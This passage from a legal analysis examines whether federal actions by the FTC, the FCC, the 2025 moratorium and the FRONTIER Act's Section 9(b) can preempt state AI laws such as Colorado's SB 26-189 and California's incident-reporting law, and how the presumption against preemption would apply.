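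SB 26-189 covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the technology must notify the people affected. The law's liability provision divides fault in lawsuits under existing discrimination law, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. None of these provisions requires a company to make its system give false answers.

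Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants finds that its system marks people down for living in certain postal codes, which screens out far more Black applicants than white ones. To reduce its legal risk in Colorado, it removes postal codes from the ranking. If it then advertises the "most accurate" ranking possible without disclosing the change, the FTC might have a deception case, assuming postal codes did help predict who would do the job well. If it tells employers that the ranking ignores postal codes and why, which Colorado allows, it is hard to see whom it has deceived.

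The FTC accepts this solution in principle. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes clear and persistent disclosure as a way to comply with both the FTC Act and laws such as Colorado's. Arnold & Porter is less sure how disclosure would work. The FTC says a notice "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, and has not clarified whether a company could simply say it designs its outputs to comply with discrimination law. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know what to disclose.

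Those doubts make compliance harder, but not impossible in the legal sense. Wyeth lost its impossibility argument because it could strengthen its drug label without waiting for the FDA's approval. An AI company is in much the same position because it does not need the FTC's approval to describe its own product.

The presumption helps if the answer is still unclear, for instance because a judge thinks no short notice could explain how a developer has adjusted a large model. The party claiming preemption would then have to show that Congress clearly meant to displace the state law. Since passing the FTC Act in 1914, Congress has let states enforce their own consumer protection laws alongside it. TechFreedom (2026), which does not usually side with state regulators, told the FTC in March that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court counted a similarly long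 congressional silence in the patient's favor.

### The FTC's best case

The agency would have a stronger case under obstacle preemption, because it would not have to show that a company cannot obey both laws. Arnold & Porter suggests it might argue that Colorado makes deception more likely by threatening developers with liability, which gives them a reason to alter outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully.

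*Geier*, the airbag case, is the best precedent for this. The federal standard for 1987 cars required automatic protection, such as airbags or automatic seatbelts, in only some of a carmaker's fleet and raised the share over time. The Department of Transportation had rejected requiring airbags in every car, partly because of cost and the risk of public backlash. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the lawsuit was preempted, even though the statute said that complying with a federal standard did not excuse a company from common-law liability. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the presumption against preemption should have allowed the suit to proceed.

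*Geier* is precedent for preemption by an agency, but it involved a binding regulation that the Department of Transportation had adopted under power Congress gave it over car safety. The FTC, by contrast, has proposed a statement of its views. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF stress this difference, and add that since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Even a binding regulation does not always preempt state law. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a suit over a minivan's lap belt, although a federal rule let the maker choose that belt, because preserving the choice was not an important purpose of the rule.

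The FTC could try to write a binding rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which lets it define particular deceptive practices. A rule requiring AI companies to make a specific disclosure would probably override a state law that forbade it. A national standard for accurate AI would be much harder to defend. The three groups think it would fail under the major-questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over an issue of great economic and political significance. The FTC also lost a similar case, *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), in which a federal appeals court struck down a formal rule that declared certain state restrictions on optometrists unfair. The court held that Section 5 gives the agency authority over people and companies, not over states acting as sovereigns. The FTC can answer that it is now regulating companies,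 but it would still need to show that they have deceived someone.

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with 20 others, adds that developers already adjust models to block instructions for weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody calls this a loss of accuracy. The attorneys general are less convincing when they cite *Cipollone* for the idea that an express preemption clause implies a limit on preemption, because Section 5 has no such clause. They are right, however, that Congress knew how to write one.

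The *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) respond to the deception theory by arguing that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, so a company that adjusts its system to comply with a state statute is doing what they expect. The comments also argue that algorithmic discrimination is itself probably an unfair practice under Section 5, citing the FTC's action against the drugstore chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. The argument about expectations is stronger for a widely known duty, such as not rejecting applicants because of their race, than for a technical requirement that most customers have never heard of.

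The statement could still influence companies. EPIC fears that the threat of an FTC investigation will discourage them from following state law, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court. But if Colorado sues a developer who argues preemption, or if the FTC sues a developer who followed Colorado's law, the judge will have to decide what Section 5 requires. The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

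### The FCC's missing subject

In September 2025, before the order, the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local obstacles to building wireline networks and asked whether AI regulation was one of them. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general objected, arguing that states are often the first to hear consumers' complaints and can respond quickly to new threats, according to JD Supra's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*. The order then directed the FCC to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. California's frontier law, which requires publishing safety protocols and reporting incidents, would be an obvious target.

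An agency's valid regulations can preempt state law under current doctrine, despite the doubts Thomas expressed in *Durnell*, but the agency must first have power over the subject. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC had told states how to calculate the depreciation of telephone equipment when they set rates for calls within their borders. It believed the states' slower methods would hold back competition and new technology. The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC because the Communications Act leaves intrastate service to the states. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some, even if acting would advance a worthwhile federal policy.

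*Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019) applied the same principle to the internet. In 2018 the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required broadband providers to treat all traffic alike, by reclassifying broadband as an "information service", a category it has very little power to regulate. It also tried to stop states from writing their own net neutrality rules. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal but struck down the blanket ban on state rules, because the FCC could not preempt states in an area where it had given up its own authority to regulate. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning to let California enforce its net neutrality law.

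The FCC has even less authority over AI developers than over broadband providers. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing, between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A chatbot does not fit this definition because it composes a new answer. It may well be an information service, which the Act defines to include a capability for "generating" information via telecommunications. The FCC lacked the power to preempt state laws in *Mozilla* because it had classified broadband as an information service.

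The FCC's best statutory argument rests on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it preempt state laws that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service or have that effect. The FCC might be able to preempt a state rule that stopped a telephone company from using AI to run its network. But a rule requiring OpenAI or xAI to publish a safety protocol doesn't prevent any company from offering telephone service.

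*Louisiana* and *Mozilla* matter more here to defenders of state laws than the presumption does. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), a case about the federal regulator of electricity transmission, the Supreme Court said that it decides "without any presumption one way or the other" whether Congress gave an agency power to act. A state could expect the presumption to help only if the FCC won on that question, and then only on remaining issues, such as whether a federal disclosure standard set a maximum or just a minimum.

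The order gave the FCC 90 days to begin its proceeding once the Commerce Department published its list of onerous state laws. Commerce missed its March 2026 deadline and still had not published the list on June 22, as the Washington Legal Foundation complained, so the FCC's 90 days had not begun.

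## What the presumption can do against a moratorium or preemption statute

The order, the FTC and the FCC all lack a statute aimed at state AI laws, but Congress could pass one. Its power over interstate commerce easily covers software sold across the country. If Congress clearly barred state AI laws, the presumption could not save them, because it only helps judges work out what Congress meant. If the wording were ambiguous, judges could still use the presumption to read it narrowly, but only in courts that apply it to express preemption clauses.

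California has already lost one AI law to an express preemption clause. AB 2655, passed in 2024, required large online platforms to block some deceptive AI-altered election content and label other such content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it bars liability under any state law "inconsistent with this section". In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal district judge in California held that Section 230 preempted AB 2655. The presumption could have done little to save the law, because making platforms responsible for their users' deepfakes is so close to what Congress prohibited.

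The decision is a weak guide to laws about developers, though, because Section 230 covers other people's content, and the maker of a chatbot would struggle to show that someone else wrote its answers.

### The political argument

Many of the arguments that defenders of state laws make about bills in Congress are about what Congress should do. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, objects to leaving oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, accepts that preemption is sometimes appropriate but wants it to be narrow and paired with strong federal rules. These arguments may persuade a senator, but no court will strike down a statute because Congress ignored them.

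The presumption has some effect on the bargaining over a federal bill. Because a vague preemption clause might fail in court, sponsors have a reason to specify which state laws they want to displace, and that gives supporters of those laws a definite proposal to oppose.

### Ten years without enforcement

The House passed the first of these proposals in May 2025 as part of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Hung (2026) traces it to Section 43201(c) of the original bill and asks what it would have done to a local ordinance in Portland. The proposal would have barred cities as well as states, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

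The House made exceptions for laws that removed obstacles to AI, generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems with similar functions, certain cost-based fees, and provisions with criminal penalties. A state could therefore have kept enforcing an ordinary ban on job discrimination against an employer that used hiring software, but Colorado could not have enforced duties written specifically for that software. The presumption might have helped states defend mixed laws, such as a general privacy law with one chapter on automated profiling. It could not have protected Colorado's 2024 act, because "otherwise regulating" plainly covered it.

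The Senate Commerce Committee's version, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) date to June 5, 2025, used broadband money to pressure states into accepting the ban. The presumption would not have applied to that dispute, just as it does not apply to the grant conditions in Executive Order 14365. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The White House then tried and failed to put the ban into a defense bill, as Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026).

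### Can Congress simply tell states to stop?

Opponents of a moratorium can also raise a constitutional objection independent of the presumption. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to pass or refrain from passing laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting and had blocked New Jersey's attempt to repeal its own prohibitions.

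The sports leagues defended the statute as ordinary preemption. Justice Alito answered that a valid preemption provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors. The betting provision created no federal rights or duties for private parties and only dictated what state law had to be.

The 2025 moratorium looks vulnerable to the same objection because it addressed states and set no federal standard for AI companies to follow. The Center for American Progress draws a similar policy distinction between preemption, which replaces state law with federal law, and a moratorium, which pauses states' authority and may put nothing in its place.

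But *Murphy* also contains the best reply. The airline statute that keeps states from regulating fares is also phrased as an order to states. Alito wrote that the phrasing did not matter because the statute in effect gave airlines a federal right to set their fares free of state control. A moratorium on state AI laws could likewise be read as giving developers a right to build and sell their systems for ten years without state restrictions. Congress could remove most of the doubt by writing that right into the text.

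The reply is probably good enough for laws that restrict companies. The federal statute stopped New Jersey from lifting a restriction on private conduct, whereas a moratorium would lift such restrictions. The objection is stronger where a state is governing itself, for example by telling its own welfare office not to let software decide who gets benefits. In that case, the moratorium would protect a private developer only indirectly, if at all.

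### From the White House framework to the June draft

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and argued that states should not regulate it or penalize developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models. The framework would leave in place generally applicable child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual abuse material.

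Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the technology industry praised the framework, but warns that a lack of consensus could cause the effort to fail. Lawmakers in states with leading AI laws objected to losing their safety and discrimination rules. The framework is a request to Congress and does not preempt any state law.

On June 4, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the preemption provision had already brought Trahan significant criticism. No state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" laws or regulations aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models, according to the text quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte,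 Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). The bar would end after three years.

Much would have depended on where development ends and deployment begins. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan list the California laws that the sponsors expected the draft to displace. One requires developers to post summaries of their training data, which fairly clearly regulates development. Another requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video, and the sponsors thought the draft would preempt it in part. But the draft preserved state rules on activities that occur "upon or after" deployment, and a company watermarks an image when a customer requests it, which is arguably after deployment. A judge applying the presumption could use that doubt to keep more of the watermarking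 law than the sponsors intended.

Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, though the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action.

### Section 9(b) and California's incident reports

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill in July, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, hire outside assessors and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.

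Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law or other requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning outside audits, incident reporting to government or the disclosure of information about catastrophic risks. The bill does not define "new", and whether California's existing duty to report safety incidents survives could depend on what that word means.

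A judge who applied the presumption would ask whether Congress clearly meant to end a duty already in force. "New" can naturally mean later than the federal act, and California's law took effect in January 2026. The June draft would have barred states from letting their laws "continue in effect", but the July bill dropped those words. On this reading, California keeps its reporting duty but cannot add to it.

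A judge looking only for the ordinary meaning would probably decide that section 9(b) does apply to California's law. The section forbids states to "enforce" as well as "adopt", which suggests that it covers laws already on the books. Its description of incidents includes stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control and catastrophic harm, much the same incidents that California's law covers. "New" would then mean additional to what federal law requires. A developer that must report a theft of its model to California as well as to the Commerce Department has an additional obligation.

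The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan supports this second reading. It describes Section 9 as aimed at state frontier-safety statutes and names California's, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315. Judges who distrust explanations from a bill's sponsors would give the summary little weight. The second reading is still somewhat better, although the word "new" is an odd fit for a provision that would end existing laws.

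None of the FRONTIER Act's four savings clauses would protect California's law. One preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, but California's law does. Another preserves rules for businesses and people who use AI, as long as those rules put no substantive obligations on developers over how they build, test or release models. The other two cover the protection of minors and the state government's own purchase or use of AI.

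California would therefore depend on the presumption, but the Ninth Circuit no longer applies it to express preemption clauses, while the Second Circuit does. The same federal clause might preempt California's law and leave New York's in force, at least until the Supreme Court decided the question.

A second phrase in Section 9 is more ambiguous. The reporting area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without saying that the incidents must be catastrophic or the model large. If a state later required the makers of small companion chatbots to report when an adult user self-harms after a conversation, the phrase, read literally, would cover that report. But its heading refers to "frontier AI", and the examples that follow are mostly serious failures of powerful systems, so the presumption would give a judge a respectable reason to read the phrase more narrowly.

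### A negligence suit under the same clause

Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the family sues the developer for negligence. Their first claim is that the developer released the model without adequate safeguards. Section 9(b) does not apply to that claim on either reading, because none of its three areas covers how safe a model has to be.

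The family also claims that the company should have published tests showing how good the model was at hacking. This does fall within the disclosure area. The developer would argue that a jury verdict imposes a "requirement", and it would have precedent for this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the word normally includes duties under judge-made common law. (The June draft barred only a "law or regulation", a phrase that the Court, in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, in 2002, had read as leaving common-law claims alone.)

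A judge applying the presumption would say that the duty to take reasonable care is centuries old, so the verdict imposes nothing "new". Going by ordinary meaning alone, the judge might well find that Section 9(b) covers the claim, because a duty to publish hacking tests is new in practice.

The savings clause should then lead both readings to the same result. Negligence law applies to surgeons, drivers and software companies, so it is generally applicable and does not target AI developers. The developer could reply that only a company like itself could face a demand to publish hacking tests, but that confuses the rule with one application of it. The bill's liability provisions also help the family. Section 5(q) gives licensed outside assessors immunity from nearly all suits over catastrophic harm but gives developers nothing similar, which suggests that the drafters would have barred suits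 against developers explicitly if they had wanted to.

Still, the July savings clauses do not name common-law claims, although the sponsors' explanation of the June draft did. Adding a sentence to the bill that expressly preserves those claims would protect injured people better than the presumption can.

The developer's one remaining argument would be an implied conflict with the rest of the act, since Section 9(c) says only that nothing in "this section" affects the preserved laws. If a licensed assessor had found the developer's precautions acceptable, the developer might say that a contrary verdict undermines the federal system, much as Honda argued in *Geier*. The presumption would help the family more here than under Section 9(b), because more courts still apply it to implied conflicts.

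### The next Congress

None of these proposals has become law. H.R. 9925 was referred to two House committees on July 23 and had seen no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

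Democrats won both chambers in November. Trahan wrote on December 1 that she was updating the FRONTIER Act to place independent evaluators inside the largest labs, require reports of near misses, and let the government order corrections or pause a model. Any such bill would also have to survive a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Preemption is an obvious thing for the two sides to trade.

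A compromise could replace Section 9's ceiling with floor preemption, which lets states be stricter than the federal minimum. The Center for American Progress offers the Clean Air Act as a model. Trahan's office had also cited that act in defense of the June draft, but for the way federal and state officials share enforcement.

Floors work well when a judge can compare numbers. A state that allows factories to emit only half the federal limit of a pollutant is plainly stricter. AI safety rules are harder to rank. Suppose federal law required a confidential report of an incident within three days, and a state required a public one within fifteen. The state's report could come later but would reach more people, and a company could argue that publishing details of a security failure makes the next attack easier.

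If the statute did not name anyone to decide which rule was "more protective", a judge would decide when a company or the state sued, and the presumption could break a tie in the state's favor. Congress could instead give the decision to an agency, as it did for car emissions. California needs an EPA waiver to set its own standards for new cars. The EPA withdrew one waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022, after a change of president. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a state might lose its stricter law when a new administration took office.
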